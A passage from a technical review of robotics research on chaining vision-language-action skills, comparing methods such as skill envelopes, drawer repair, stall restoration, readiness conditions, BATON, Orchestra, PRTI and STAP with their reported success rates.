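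Two tools use the envelopes. CHECK looks up the largest value of *E*ₖ within each leftover object and reports a blockage if it is at least 0.05. With 50 recorded runs, this means the arm passed through some part of the object's space in at least three of them. CHECK ignores objects that the next skill is meant to handle. FREE looks for a place outside the envelopes of all the remaining skills to put a blocking object, so that it doesn't block a later step.

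The total overlap between the leftovers and the envelope predicted collisions well. When a handoff with a collision was compared with one without, the overlap was larger for the collision 94.6% of the time (98.6% for drawers and 84.7% for loose objects). A single depth camera did almost as well as exact positions from the simulator, at 94.4%.

The team also asked three vision-language models to judge whether the next skill would succeed, in some tests giving them written entry conditions like those of BATON, another system for chaining VLA skills. The best model ranked a success above a failure 79.3% of the time, compared with 90.2% for the envelopes. The envelopes had an advantage in this comparison, because the team had used earlier outcomes to fit the small model that converts overlap into a probability of success. The envelopes also did better at predicting collisions, which needs no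 such fitting, by 96.1% to 86.6%. The vision-language models had trouble telling one skill from another. One predicted that an open drawer would block nearly every skill, including turning on the stove.

An envelope describes how a skill moves from its validated start states. If an unfamiliar image makes the arm move differently, the envelope no longer applies. The method therefore suits a policy like π0.5, which keeps to its usual path when the scene changes, better than one that behaves erratically. Low overlap rules out only a collision, so the skill may still fail for another reason.

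### Closing drawers before they cause trouble

A warning is useful only if the robot can fix the problem. The frozen π0.5 could open drawers but closed them in only 1 of 280 attempts, across two wordings of the instruction. A short hand-written program that slides the drawer shut worked in 138 of 140 attempts. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the VLA do the tasks it has learned and use ordinary code to repair the scene between them.

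| Next skill succeeds | All 640 handoffs | Middle drawer open | Top drawer open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-homing only | 82.8% | 38.9% | 42.0% |
| Repair after the arm hits something | 91.4% | 84.4% | 80.0% |
| CHECK and repair before the skill starts | 92.3% | 95.6% | 94.0% |
| Simulator restores the leftovers | 92.8% | 93.3% | 92.0% |

The drawer columns come from 140 new handoffs. In these handoffs, repairing the scene in advance worked better than waiting for a collision, perhaps because a collision can disturb the arm or other objects.

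A much simpler rule, closing every open drawer, matched CHECK's 92.3% success rate but led to 20 unnecessary repairs. CHECK might be more valuable where repairs are slow or risky.

These figures measure only whether the next skill succeeds. If the earlier skill's job was to open the drawer, closing it undoes that work. The full method therefore reopens the drawer afterward, and the tests on longer chains count a run as successful only if every goal holds at the end of the run.

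For those chains, the system also chooses the order of the skills. It estimates each skill's probability of success from the overlaps it expects, then picks the order with the highest product of these probabilities. Opening a drawer last, for example, prevents later skills from running into the open drawer. On 128 chains of three or four steps involving drawers, a random order with re-homing succeeded in 29.7% of runs. Choosing the order and repairing the scene raised this to 93.8%, slightly above the 90.6% with simulator resets.

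This comparison changes the order and adds repairs at the same time, so it does not show how much each contributed overall. Repairs clearly mattered in 32 of the chains, which required two open drawers and had no order that avoided a conflict. The number of successful runs on these chains rose from 0 to 28.

The repairs covered only two drawers. The tests used one policy in one kitchen, with a fixed planning procedure, and did not include moving loose objects to places chosen by FREE. The drawers account for most of the failures after re-homing in this kitchen, but a robot in a crowded kitchen would also need a way to move loose objects.

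### Detecting a stall and restoring the scene

Wagh and colleagues restore the scene with a learned policy, and only after a skill has stalled. They first tried several ways to avoid restoration:

- They gave a skill eight attempts from the same state. From a normal start, this raised success from 35% to 100%, but from the handoff states all eight attempts failed. As with SkillWeave's sampled movements, extra attempts can't help if the policy never produces the right one.
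- They trained a diffusion policy on the same demonstrations. It succeeded in up to 70% of runs from normal starts and in none from the handoff states.
- They used a world model, a network that predicts future camera images, to make the images look familiar, to detect stalls and to plan actions. None of these uses solved the problem.
- They fine-tuned the skills on about 6,000 demonstrations from handoff states. The chains then succeeded in 11.7% of runs, compared with 7.6% before.

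Fine-tuning on more data of this kind did little, but more varied data might do better. Restoring the scene by replaying demonstrations, returning to an earlier skill or running an opposite skill from the library also failed.

Their own system has three learned parts. A monitor estimates from the camera images how far the current skill has progressed, and raises an alarm if the estimate stops rising. The team had also tried an alarm for images that a world model predicted poorly, but a stalled robot produces almost identical images, which are very easy to predict.

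After an alarm, a restoration policy takes over for at most 150 steps and tries to return the drawer to its usual position. The system then moves the arm back to its home position and resumes the interrupted skill. The team trained the restoration policy with reinforcement learning from about 14,000 stalled states recorded in the chains, rewarding it for moving the drawer closer to its target and penalizing it for disturbing other objects. Because restoration is imperfect, the team also fine-tuned the skills on 581 demonstrations from the handoff states that occur during recovery.

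| Method | Whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| No recovery | 7.6% |
| Re-home the arm and retry | 12.9% |
| Fine-tuned skills only | 11.4% |
| Detection and restoration only | 17.5% |
| Full system | 26.5% |
| Simulator restores everything | 51.8% |

The full system does better than retrying, so its gain does not come only from extra time. The statistical evidence is modest. Across ten chains, comparing the full system with no recovery gave *p* = 0.047, and neither restoration nor fine-tuning had a significant effect alone. More accurate detection would probably not help much. When the simulator supplied exact handoff times, success was 22.6%, slightly lower than with the monitor.

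Whether restoration helped depended on what the stalled skill had to do. In one chain, an open drawer blocked the robot from putting a bowl on top of the cabinet. Restoration raised success from 0% to 27%, while retrying did not help. In another, the stalled skill was meant to operate the drawer, so restoration worked against it, and success fell from 32% to 21%. In three chains, a loose object caused the failure, and the system never succeeded because it could restore only drawers. A separate policy for restoring objects succeeded in 65% of its own tests but brought whole-chain success to only about 10%.

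On a real arm running π0.5, the system recovered 3 of 21 failed attempts, compared with 0 of 19 without restoration, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The monitor's alarms were also not reliably better than guessing. The monitor used only an external camera, which often could not show whether the gripper had grasped the object. The arm could make the motions of placing a cup with an empty gripper, and the monitor would register normal progress.

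## BEHAVIOR-1K: deciding when a skill is finished and the next can begin

A VLA outputs actions for as long as the controller runs it. Its demonstrations end when the task is complete, but the usual training objective does not teach the policy to signal completion. Something else has to decide when to change the instruction, and that decision also determines the state in which the next skill starts.

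Skills vary too much in length for the simplest rule, a time limit, to work. In demonstrations from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of everyday activities in simulated homes, pressing a button takes about 10 seconds on average and opening a door about 31. The current camera image is not always enough to choose the next skill either. *ManiUnit* (Wei, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of making microwave popcorn. The robot faces a closed microwave door before it puts the bag in, and again after the bag is inside and the door is shut. The two views look alike, but the robot should open the door the first time and turn on the microwave the second time.

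Engineers can train a VLA to detect when a skill is finished. In *SeqVLA*, Yang, An and colleagues (2025) added a small output to π0 that estimates the probability that the current skill is unfinished. They trained it on demonstrations in which people had marked each frame as before or after completion. When the probability falls below 0.2, the robot stops, re-homes its arms and receives the next instruction. With a threshold of 0.1, the robot rarely stopped, and when the threshold was too high, it often stopped early.

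### An agent that checks every skill

Rui and colleagues gave the decision to a separate vision-language model. They cut BEHAVIOR-1K demonstrations into single skills and trained six versions of π0.5, each on a group of similar skills. An agent then carries out a household task in a loop:

1. The agent chooses a skill and its objects, and states a postcondition, which is what must be true when the skill is done.
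2. The VLA runs for 200 simulation steps, or about 7 seconds.
3. The vision-language model looks at the views from the robot's head and both wrists and judges whether the postcondition holds.
4. If the answer is yes with a confidence above 0.6, the agent moves on. Otherwise the skill continues until its budget runs out, usually after 800 steps, or until the agent changes the plan.

The team first tested the skills in isolation, from simulator states saved at the start of each skill in the demonstrations:

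| Skill | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Navigate to an object | 27 of 35 |
| Pick up | 28 of 29 |
| Place in a container | 11 of 13 |
| Place on a surface | 6 of 6 |
| Open a door | 7 of 7 |
| Close a door | 4 of 6 |
| Turn on a switch | 7 of 8 |

They then ran ten household tasks three times each. An annotator watched the videos and measured how much of each task's reference plan the robot completed. Over the 30 runs, it completed 19.5% on average. The robot completed half of the four-step plan for turning on a radio and 46% of the eight-step popcorn plan, but only 6% of the 26-step plan for freezing pies and none of the plan for hiding Easter eggs.

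### Near the object or within reach of it

A navigation skill can satisfy a loose postcondition and still leave the robot unable to grasp anything. The team therefore compared two postconditions for navigation, using the same tasks and policies. One required the robot to reach the right area, and the other required the target to be within arm's reach.

| Result over ten runs | Right area | Within arm's reach |
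|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 0 | 1 |
| Navigation attempts | 74 | 99 |
| Failures of readiness | 23 | 35 |
| Failures to find the right object | 31 | 37 |
| Failures to carry out the action | 61 | 58 |

The stricter rule sent the robot back to navigate more often. In the radio task, this brought it close enough to press the switch, but one success in ten could easily be luck. The radio progress scores come from three runs, all using the strict rule, and the spread of those scores implies that the two unsuccessful runs completed only one step of four.

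The rise in readiness failures does not mean the robot navigated worse, because stopping two metres from a can counts as a success under the loose rule but a failure under the strict one. The robot also made more attempts, and readiness failures per navigation attempt rose only from 31% to 35%.

With the strict rule, the team sorted 130 failed attempts by cause:

| Cause | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
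| The grasp did not close or hold | 31 |
| The robot reached a handle, switch or button but did not operate it | 15 |
| The robot put the object in the wrong position | 12 |
| The target was out of view, or the robot chose the wrong object | 37 |
| Navigation stopped out of arm's reach | 35 |

Only the last row is labeled "next-skill readiness", but handoffs may have contributed to the failures in the other rows. A grasp can miss because the robot started it from a bad angle, and opening a door can turn the cameras away from the next target. A grasp can also fail for reasons unrelated to the handoff. The labels are based on the vision-language model's stated reasons, which are not enough to determine whether a handoff contributed.

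Two authors judged a sample of cases without seeing the model's verdicts. They agreed with 20 of the 21 failure verdicts on which they could reach a joint decision. The published audit gives no matching figure for success verdicts, which matter more at a handoff because a wrong one lets the next skill start from an unfinished state.

### Do these failures prove a shift?

Rui and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to start states that were absent from the skills' training. Low success on whole tasks would not be enough to show this. Navigation succeeded in 77% of isolated tests, so six navigations in a row would succeed only 21% of the time even with perfect handoffs. A robot carrying three cans to a bin needs six navigations, three grasps and three placements, and at the isolated success rates it would finish in about 11% of runs. Policies trained on complete BEHAVIOR-1K tasks also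 do poorly. Wei and colleagues report that the winner of the benchmark's 2025 challenge succeeded in 12.4% of runs on the held-out test.

The number of completed steps is more informative. If each run ended at the first failure, the example robot would complete 37% of its twelve steps on average. In Rui and colleagues' rubbish-collecting task, which also has a twelve-step plan, their robot completed 22%, even though the agent could retry failed skills. With two equally good tries at every skill, the example robot would finish the whole task in 67% of runs. The real results therefore look worse than expected from the skills' isolated success rates. But there were only three runs, and a second try that starts where the first went wrong is seldom as likely to succeed as a fresh start.

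In one round of ten runs, 100 of 232 individual skill attempts succeeded (43%), compared with 90 of 104 (87%) when skills were tested in isolation. The vision-language model judged both sets, although people also reviewed the isolated results. Some of the gap probably comes from retries, because the agent may attempt a skill many times from nearly the same bad state. The two settings also had different mixes of skills.

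The decisive test would run the same chains but restore a clean start state before each skill. If each skill then succeeded as often as it did in isolation, the handoff states would be the cause of the lower success rates in the chains. The team could not run this test because its live system had no way to restore clean start states.

Wei and colleagues' benchmark provides part of the missing evidence. It resets the simulator to the start of a demonstrated skill and judges success by a fixed rule. It then repeats the test with the same target and rule after moving the robot's base or changing the joint positions of its arms or torso. The team rejected changes that would make the skill impossible to begin, such as those that made the robot lose an object it must place.

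| Success rate | Demonstrated start | Base moved | Joints changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarVLA-PI, full benchmark | 60.1% | 51.2% | 26.5% |
| StarVLA-GR00T, full benchmark | 63.5% | 51.3% | 28.2% |
| π0.5, smaller benchmark | 80.0% | 65.8% | 53.0% |

Changing the joint positions cut the first two policies' success by about 56% and π0.5's by about a third. This is direct evidence that an unfamiliar pose can make a skill fail in these homes. The test does not measure how often real handoffs produce such poses, because the team constructed the changes instead of recording where earlier skills ended.

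### A readiness condition for the next skill

The arm's-reach rule works before a grasp but may be wrong before another skill. Rui and colleagues propose a more general check. Let φ be the postcondition of the current skill and ρ a readiness condition for the next. The agent should move on only when φ and ρ both hold. The content of ρ depends on the next skill and its objects:

- before picking up an object, the robot can see it and reach it for a grasp;
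- before opening a door, the robot can see and reach the handle or edge;
- before placing an object in a container, the robot is holding the object, the container is within reach, and its opening looks usable.

The nine skills would need nine such templates, whereas writing a condition for each ordered pair would take 81. The team has not tested the proposal. The templates are declared initiation sets, and none includes obstacles such as an open drawer. In the kitchen experiments, measured skill envelopes predicted success better than vision-language models that judged the scene, including in tests where the models were given written entry conditions.

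Another approach is to train the skill to work from a simply defined set of starting poses. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation*, train a VLA only on the parts of a task that involve contact, starting from varied poses 8 to 12 cm above the grasp point. They give the agent the same rule, so it moves the gripper into that region, runs the VLA briefly, checks the result, and repositions the gripper if the attempt failed.

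They compared this with Harness VLA, an earlier system in which a language-model agent calls a frozen VLA trained on whole tasks. Both halves of the change helped on 50 simulated tabletop tasks:

| Success rate | Original agent | Agent with the handoff rule |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on whole tasks | 72.0% | 86.0% |
| Policy trained on contact segments | 93.0% | 98.4% |

The agent also usually followed the rule on the first handoff. In 91.1% of cases, the gripper was then within 4 cm of the policy's training movements, where the policy succeeded at least 82.2% of the time. When the Harness VLA agent adjusted the arm and called its policy again, the gripper was 8 cm from the training movements on average, and only 36.8% of those episodes succeeded.

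The table does not fully isolate the effect of the readiness condition, because the handoff rule also limits how long the VLA runs and has the agent check and retry, and the two policies started from different pretrained models. The condition depends only on the gripper's position, so it would not detect whether a potato is in a bowl.

### BATON: conditions stored at each boundary

Xu, Shang and Ferrara (2026), in *Don't Drop the Baton*, let the agent find out which conditions matter for each pair of skills. In their system, BATON, a language-model agent moves the arm through free space with computed motions and calls a frozen VLA only for contact. It uses three kinds of stored condition:

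- A readiness condition applies just before the VLA takes over. For placing something in a basket, it might require the gripper to be inside the rim. A verifier checks this in the wrist camera's view, and the agent repositions the arm if the check fails.
- An entry condition belongs to the boundary between two subtasks. After opening a door, for example, the gripper may still be rotated. If the next subtask needs it upright, the agent turns it back first.
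- A lookahead condition affects how the robot does the earlier subtask. If an object has to go into a narrow space, the agent chooses a grasp that leaves enough clearance.

The entry condition depends on both neighbouring subtasks, because what the earlier one leaves behind matters only if it affects the later one. The lookahead condition covers problems, such as an unsuitable grip, that can't be fixed at the boundary without redoing the earlier work.

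The agent learns the conditions by trial and error. It practises each subtask until it succeeds once, then joins neighbouring subtasks into pairs and the pairs into longer chains. When a new pair fails, it looks for the cause at the boundary. Suppose each of five subtasks needs four attempts on average to succeed once. Practising them separately takes about 20 attempts, while waiting for all five to succeed in one run would take about 4⁵, or 1,024, if the agent learned nothing from partial success. But one success does not make a subtask reliable, so some failures the agent attributes to a boundary may come from the skill itself.

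Xu and colleagues tested BATON on RoboMemArena, a set of 26 simulated household tasks with three to nine stages each. The agent practiced each task for 20 episodes with the objects in one arrangement, then was tested in ten other arrangements.

| Method | Whole tasks completed | Stages completed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| Harness VLA, same VLA and language model as BATON | 23.1% | 37.9% |
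| Best earlier method | 46.1% | 63.9% |
| BATON | 63.5% | 82.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 37.7% in task success is relative to the best earlier method. The difference is 17.4 percentage points.

The direct test of the handoffs removed one kind of condition at a time and kept the practice on separate subtasks. Whole-task success fell from 63.5% to 30.4% without entry conditions, to 37.7% without lookahead and to about 47% without readiness checks. Removing entry conditions lowered success most in counting tasks, where it fell from 64.3% to 21.4%, and in tasks with hidden objects, where it fell from 50.0% to 9.1%. In the hidden-object tasks, the robot opens and closes several drawers or a microwave. In the more loosely connected "sequence" tasks, success fell only from 87.5% to 77.5%.

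This is strong evidence that something at the boundaries needed correcting. The test does not separate the effect of detecting a problem from the effect of repairing it, because removing an entry condition removes both. The team also did not try re-homing the arm after every subtask. Several of the repairs described in the paper turn the wrist back to a usual pose, and re-homing alone recovered most of the loss in the LIBERO kitchen.

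On a real arm, BATON completed 19 of 40 trials and Harness VLA completed 11. BATON again did better, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Handoff repair in shared code

Chen and colleagues' Recursia system puts the handoff in a separate piece of code that many tasks can share. Each skill has a precondition, a program, a postcondition and a limit on time or other resources. Before the next skill starts, the handoff code updates the robot's information about the scene and checks that the next precondition is met and earlier results still hold. It can then look again, attempt a limited recovery or stop. For example, after releasing an object, the gripper has to move away before it can begin another grasp.

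When a task fails, a language model looks for the first requirement that the robot violated and proposes a repair to one part of the shared code. Repairing a skill did not always repair the chain. After one change, the program for turning on a stove succeeded in all ten tests, up from none, but the task of turning on the stove and then moving a pan still failed in all ten. In the runs the team inspected, the arm lost the pan after trying to grasp it.

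Another repair targeted the handoff from carrying a book to lowering it into a narrow opening. Runs in which the book's sideways position kept the robot from releasing it fell from eight to two, but completed tasks rose only from none to one of ten because other failures then appeared.

On a real robot arm, Recursia completed 20 of 30 runs of three new combinations of actions, compared with 8 of 30 for a system that stored its lessons only in a text document. The largest gain was in putting a bowl on a plate and then a mug in the bowl, which succeeded in all ten runs instead of two. These results also reflect repairs to skills, tools and checks, so they do not measure the effect of handoff repair alone.

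The documented code is also less strict than the design. Its check for whether an object is properly placed runs in the background and cannot stop the chain. The main program records each skill's result and starts the next skill regardless.

### Orchestra: predicting progress and discarding old actions

Consulting a language model at every step is slow, so Orchestra (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve*) instead uses a small network to estimate how far the current subtask has progressed. The training labels come automatically from dividing each demonstrated subtask into eleven equal parts. The network learns to predict the current part from the instruction, the robot's joints, the marked positions of the relevant objects and six recent frames from each camera.

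At each decision, the VLA proposes 50 actions while the network estimates progress from the same scene. If the network predicts any of the first ten parts, the robot carries out the first 30 actions and decides again. If it predicts the last part, Orchestra does the following:

1. It discards the proposed actions, since the VLA chose them for the old instruction.
2. It records the subtask as complete and takes the next one from the plan.
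3. It clears the recent images and finds the new subtask's objects where they are now.
4. It asks the VLA for new actions.

Suppose the robot has to uncover a block and then cover it again. The plan can specify in advance that the second subtask needs the cover, but not where the cover will be, because that depends on where the robot puts it down. Clearing the images also means the new subtask starts with a short history, as its demonstrations did.

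Wen and colleagues tested the timing of 500 switches against the simulator's exact record of completion:

| Method | Too early | On time | Only when time ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for "done" or "not done" | 1.2% | 55.4% | 43.4% |
| Progress network, current frame only | 12.8% | 77.0% | 10.2% |
| Progress network, six frames | 2.6% | 96.6% | 0.8% |

Another test used sequences of 6 to 18 subtasks in five simulated settings. Given the whole instruction at once, π0.5 completed an average of 0.93 subtasks in a row, although it succeeded in 85.0% of isolated tests. When Orchestra gave the same policy one subtask at a time, the average rose to 3.60, so most of the original failure was not a handoff problem. With a policy that also received object positions and recent images, the average rose to 7.35.

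A better measure of the handoffs is the success rate over all subtasks the robot attempted in a sequence. This was 76.0% for the base policy, 9 points below its isolated rate, and 86.7% for the improved policy, compared with 95.2% in isolation. Some loss therefore remained after Orchestra took over planning and switching.

Poor timing explains almost none of the shortfall. When the simulator supplied the exact moment of completion, the improved policy completed 7.374 subtasks instead of 7.350. In a task that involved picking up a series of objects, it managed only 2.20 of 10 even with exact timing. Zhang and colleagues found a similar result in their two-skill tasks. Their best policy completed 19.7% of runs with exact switching and 17.4% with learned switching, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even when the next skill starts at the right time, it still has to work from the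 state the previous skill left.

Wen and colleagues did not test a version of Orchestra that carried out the pending actions, so these tests do not show how much discarding them helps. Of 65 failures on a real robot, 57 came from grasping, placing or other movements, and four from the estimate of progress.

### Stopping too early and too late

If the controller stops a skill too early, the robot may still be holding an object it should have released. The next skill then starts from a state outside the earlier skill's termination set, and a system that has recorded the earlier skill as complete will not go back to it. Orchestra's labels allow some early stops by design. In a subtask of 110 frames, the last ten count as complete, so the network can correctly predict the final part while nine frames of movement remain.

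Stopping a skill late wastes time, and the policy keeps acting past the end of its demonstrations, where it may disturb what it has just done. If the controller never detects completion, the chain stalls. In one of Orchestra's real runs, the robot had put the bread in place, but the network did not detect this in time to start the next subtask.

A false report of failure can be worse than a delay. In one of Recursia's tests, the robot had picked up the right book, but the check afterwards detected a similar book on the table and reported a failed lift. The program then opened the gripper and tried again.

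The best threshold depends on these costs. Let *q* be the probability that the skill is complete, *c*ₑ the cost of stopping an unfinished skill, and *c*ₗ the cost of running a finished one until the next check. Stopping is the better choice when (1 − *q*)*c*ₑ is less than *qc*ₗ, which means

*q* > *c*ₑ / (*c*ₑ + *c*ₗ).

SeqVLA stops when it estimates at least an 80% chance of completion. This is the right threshold if stopping early is four times as bad as stopping late. Rui and colleagues use 0.6, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.5 if the vision-language model's stated confidence is an accurate probability. One threshold is unlikely to suit every skill. Stopping early does little harm when a robot is driving to a counter, because it can drive on. Stopping late is the greater risk when it is pouring into a cup, because it cannot undo a spill.

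More frequent checks detect completion sooner but give the judge more chances to report it wrongly. For a skill that needs 700 steps, checking every 200 steps gives three checks before it finishes, and checking every 50 gives thirteen. If each check has an independent 2% chance of wrongly reporting completion, the risk of an early stop rises from 6% to 23%, while the average delay after completion falls from about 100 steps to 25, or from 3.3 seconds to 0.8. Rui and colleagues plan to compare intervals of 50, 100 and 200 steps but have so far tested only 200.

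## Skills combined in orders they were not trained for

An engineer can train a skill on its handoff states only if they know which skill comes before it. Policy sequencing, which Nouri and colleagues use for chains with a fixed order, takes these states from one known predecessor. But a household robot may have to run its skills in a different order for each request.

A library of ten skills has 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of different skills and 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 four-skill sequences without repeats. If each run takes a minute, testing every pair fifty times would take 75 hours, and testing every four-skill sequence fifty times would take 175 days. Testing only the pairs would miss failures that depend on more than one earlier skill. Many sequences probably produce similar states, but an engineer can't always tell in advance which ones.

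The two-skill tasks in which re-homing helped less than in LIBERO come from RoboCombine, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, and they show how much the preceding skill can affect success. Several of them end with the robot turning a switch. Motus, the most successful of the four policies tested, completed both skills in 7 of 20 runs when it first had to put bread in a basket, but in none of 20 when it first had to put a container on a plate. Yet in isolated tests, Motus placed the container more reliably than the bread, succeeding 98% of the time versus 91%.

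### Training for the worst order

*Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization* (Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) models the ordering of skills as a game. Each time a skill finishes, an adversary picks the next one to minimize the robot's reward.

The main example is a small simulated racing car with a separate skill for each of five track segments: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. A car that leaves a bend close to a wall and pointed at it has completed that segment but may be unable to drive the next one. The best place to leave the bend depends on the next segment, but the skill for the bend has no information about which segment that is.

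Let *V*(*s*, σ) be the reward the car can expect from state *s* onwards if its next segment is σ. In the game, finishing a segment in state *s* is worth

min over σ of *V*(*s*, σ).

Each skill learns to maximise the reward for its own segment plus this value. T-STAR also rewarded skills for ending in a good state, but it scored that state by how well it suited one known successor.

For example, suppose a car leaving a bend on the left of the track completes the next segment 99% of the time if it is a right turn and 60% if it is a left turn, while a car leaving in the centre completes either turn 75% of the time. If the two turns are equally common, the car on the left succeeds 79.5% of the time on average. Training for the worst case favours the centre, which lowers the average success rate by 4.5 percentage points but raises the worst-case rate by 15.

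The game is slightly harder than driving a fixed track, because the adversary sees where the car ends up before choosing the next segment. The reward the skills can guarantee in the game is therefore a lower bound on their expected reward for any fixed order.

The team developed two algorithms from soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method that trains a policy together with a Q-function, which estimates the future reward of taking a given action in a given state. The first, ROSAC, trains all the skills in the same runs:

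1. The current skill runs until it completes its segment.
2. The algorithm estimates the value of every possible next skill. It usually starts the one with the lowest value and occasionally picks one at random.
3. It updates all the skills, using the minimum above as the value of a finished segment.

The second, AROSAC, can train the skills in parallel:

1. The algorithm fixes the value estimates from the previous round.
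2. Each skill trains separately and receives the lowest of these values as a final reward when it finishes.
3. The algorithm adds the skills' end states to a shared pool, from which every skill draws its start states in the next round.

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that, for problems with a finite number of states, a simpler version of the learning procedure converges to the best policy for the game. The proof does not extend to the neural-network versions.

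The experiments tested both algorithms on the car, which had to drive up to 25 segments in a row, and on a point-like robot that had to cross up to five identical rooms, leaving each by the left, right or upper exit. If any segment can follow any other, there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ tracks of 25 segments. Some tests used random orders, and others used orders that a search procedure chose to make the skills fail.

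Both algorithms outperformed all four alternatives in both environments, and ROSAC did better than AROSAC. Two of the alternatives were general methods for training against an adversary. Another separately trained each skill from hand-designed start states.

The fourth alternative, AROSAC without the final reward, provides the most informative comparison. It trained on the same kind of pool of handoff states, in the style of DAgger, but its skills could not complete long sequences. In the rooms, the robot sometimes left through the left half of an exit, which made the right exit of the next room hard to reach. In these environments, the skills therefore needed to learn which end states to avoid, in addition to training on the handoff states.

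The experiments do not measure how much worst-case training reduces average performance. The new algorithms also did better than the alternatives on random orders, but none of the alternatives was the same algorithm trained for the average order. Random and deliberately difficult orders gave similar results because, with so few skills, a random order often includes a difficult pair. One variant chose the next skill at random during training and needed more experience to learn, but it still used the lowest value as the final reward, so it does not isolate the effect on average performance either.

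These environments are also simpler than a home because every room or track segment is new, so only the robot's own position and motion carry over from one skill to the next. In a home, other changes would carry over too, such as a drawer left open. The designer would also have to limit the adversary's choices, which the algorithms allow. If the adversary could choose "put down the cup" when the robot is not holding one, the lowest value would be close to zero wherever the previous skill ended, so the final reward would not help train that skill. Even with such limits, adding a skill to the library can change which successor is worst, so the existing skills may need retraining.

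### Start states that do not depend on the order

RoboCombine first tried teaching whole sequences to a VLA trained on separate skills. It continued the VLA's training with demonstrations of some two-skill tasks, each with one instruction for the whole task. The resulting policy completed 40.0% of runs on the combinations in the demonstrations, 15.0% on new combinations that partly overlapped with them, and 4.4% on new combinations with no overlap. Its success rate over all the new combinations was 7.7%.

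Their alternative, Pose Robust Task Initialization (PRTI), uses no demonstrations of combined skills:

1. It collects states from the late parts of successful single-skill demonstrations, including the positions of the objects and grippers and any contact between them.
2. For each skill, it keeps the states from which that skill is still possible.
3. It restarts the skill from these states in simulation to produce new single-skill training runs.
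4. It continues training the policy on equal shares of the original and new runs, always with the instruction for a single skill.

The late part of one skill's demonstration resembles the state in which another skill may have to start. The amount of new data grows with the number of skills rather than the number of orders. But like overlapping training segments, the demonstrations may not include the unusual states in which the learned policy itself ends.

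The team applied PRTI to π0.5 and compared the result with the original policy, a policy trained from randomly altered start states, and re-homing the robot between skills. The simulator supplied the correct skill order and the moment to switch. The team ran each version 380 times, 20 times on each of 19 tasks. The counts for the first skill are calculated from the published success rates.

| Version | First skill succeeds | Second skill succeeds after the first | Both succeed |
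|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 133 of 380 | 10 of 133 (7.5%) | 2.63% |
| Random start states | 128 of 380 | 16 of 128 (12.5%) | 4.21% |
| Robot re-homed | 121 of 380 | 36 of 121 (29.8%) | 9.47% |
| PRTI | 173 of 380 | 69 of 173 (39.9%) | 18.16% |

Random start states improved the second skill so little that the improvement could be due to chance. This is not surprising if useful start states are rare. If a gripper's pose has six coordinates and real handoffs occupy a fifth of the range of each, only one random pose in 5⁶, or 15,625, would resemble a handoff. States from the ends of demonstrations are physically plausible and much more likely to be relevant.

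Rui and colleagues suggested that more data from the usual start states would mostly cover situations the skills already handle. The RoboCombine results suggest that adding more varied start states is not enough either, unless they resemble the states that skills leave behind. Even data from handoff states can bring only a small gain. In the kitchen chains of Wagh and colleagues, fine-tuning on thousands of such demonstrations added about four percentage points.

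The comparison with re-homing is less clear than it looks from the totals. PRTI nearly doubled the success rate for whole tasks, but more than half of that improvement came from the first skill, which has no handoff before it. The second skill's chained success rate rose from 29.8% to 39.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. PRTI may have made the skills more robust in general. The original policy's first skill succeeded in only 35% of runs, whereas π0.5 averages about 83% on the benchmark's separate skills, so something other than handoffs caused many failures. The extra objects in the two-skill scenes may be one cause. The team did not test PRTI together with re-homing.

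PRTI's 18.16% is also not directly comparable with the 7.7% from training on full instructions, because PRTI was given the order and timing, and its figure covers all 19 tasks, not only those missing from the other policy's demonstrations. The 40.0% on demonstrated combinations suggests that if an engineer knows the order in advance, demonstrations of it are still worth collecting.

The team ran 13 sequences of two to five skills five times each on a real two-armed robot and scored each run from 0 to 1 by how far it got. PRTI raised the average score from 0.75 to 0.80, improving eight sequences and worsening one. Giving the instructions one at a time mattered far more. On the four sequences that did not overlap with the demonstrations, a policy trained on full instructions averaged 0.05, while one that received each instruction separately averaged about 0.9 with or without PRTI.

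### Planning each movement with the later skills in mind

*STAP* (Sequencing Task-Agnostic Policies; Agia, Migimatsu and colleagues, 2022) leaves the skills unchanged and plans how the robot uses them. Each skill is a movement with adjustable parameters, such as where and at what angle to grip an object. A policy learns good parameters for that skill alone from 200,000 practice attempts. The same attempts train a model that predicts the state the skill will produce and a Q-function *Q*(*s*, *a*), which here estimates the probability that the skill succeeds from state *s* with parameters *a*.

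A separate planner supplies the order of the skills. STAP then searches for the parameters *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ that maximise

*Q*₁(*s*₁, *a*₁) × *Q*₂(*s*₂, *a*₂) × … × *Q*ₙ(*s*ₙ, *a*ₙ),

where *s*₁ is the current state and the model predicts the others. Unlike the usual product of isolated success rates, this one evaluates each skill at its expected handoff state. If the predictions are accurate, it equals the chain's real probability of success.

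In one task, a robot has to pick up a hook and use it to pull a distant block within reach. The best grip for picking up the hook may leave the block out of reach, so STAP can choose a different one. The chaining policy for the surgical robot could make the same kind of choice, but it had to be trained on each whole task, while STAP only has to run a new search when the order of skills changes.

The team tested STAP on nine simulated tasks of four to ten skills, with 100 object arrangements per task. They compared it with Deep Affordance Foresight, an earlier planning method that they trained separately on each task. STAP had not been trained on any of the tasks, yet it did about as well as the earlier method on four and better on two. When the team applied the earlier method's models to related tasks, those models matched STAP on two tasks and had fairly low success on the rest.

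In a smaller test on two of the easier tasks, STAP succeeded almost as often as a planner that tried every candidate in the simulator, and took roughly a ten-thousandth of the time. Running the skills without planning also worked well on these tasks, so the test supports the accuracy of STAP's predictions more than the need for planning.

### When the success predictor is wrong

The Q-functions have the same weakness as the skills because they learn only from the states in each skill's own training. Agia (2026) warns in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that they can give "spuriously high" values in other states.

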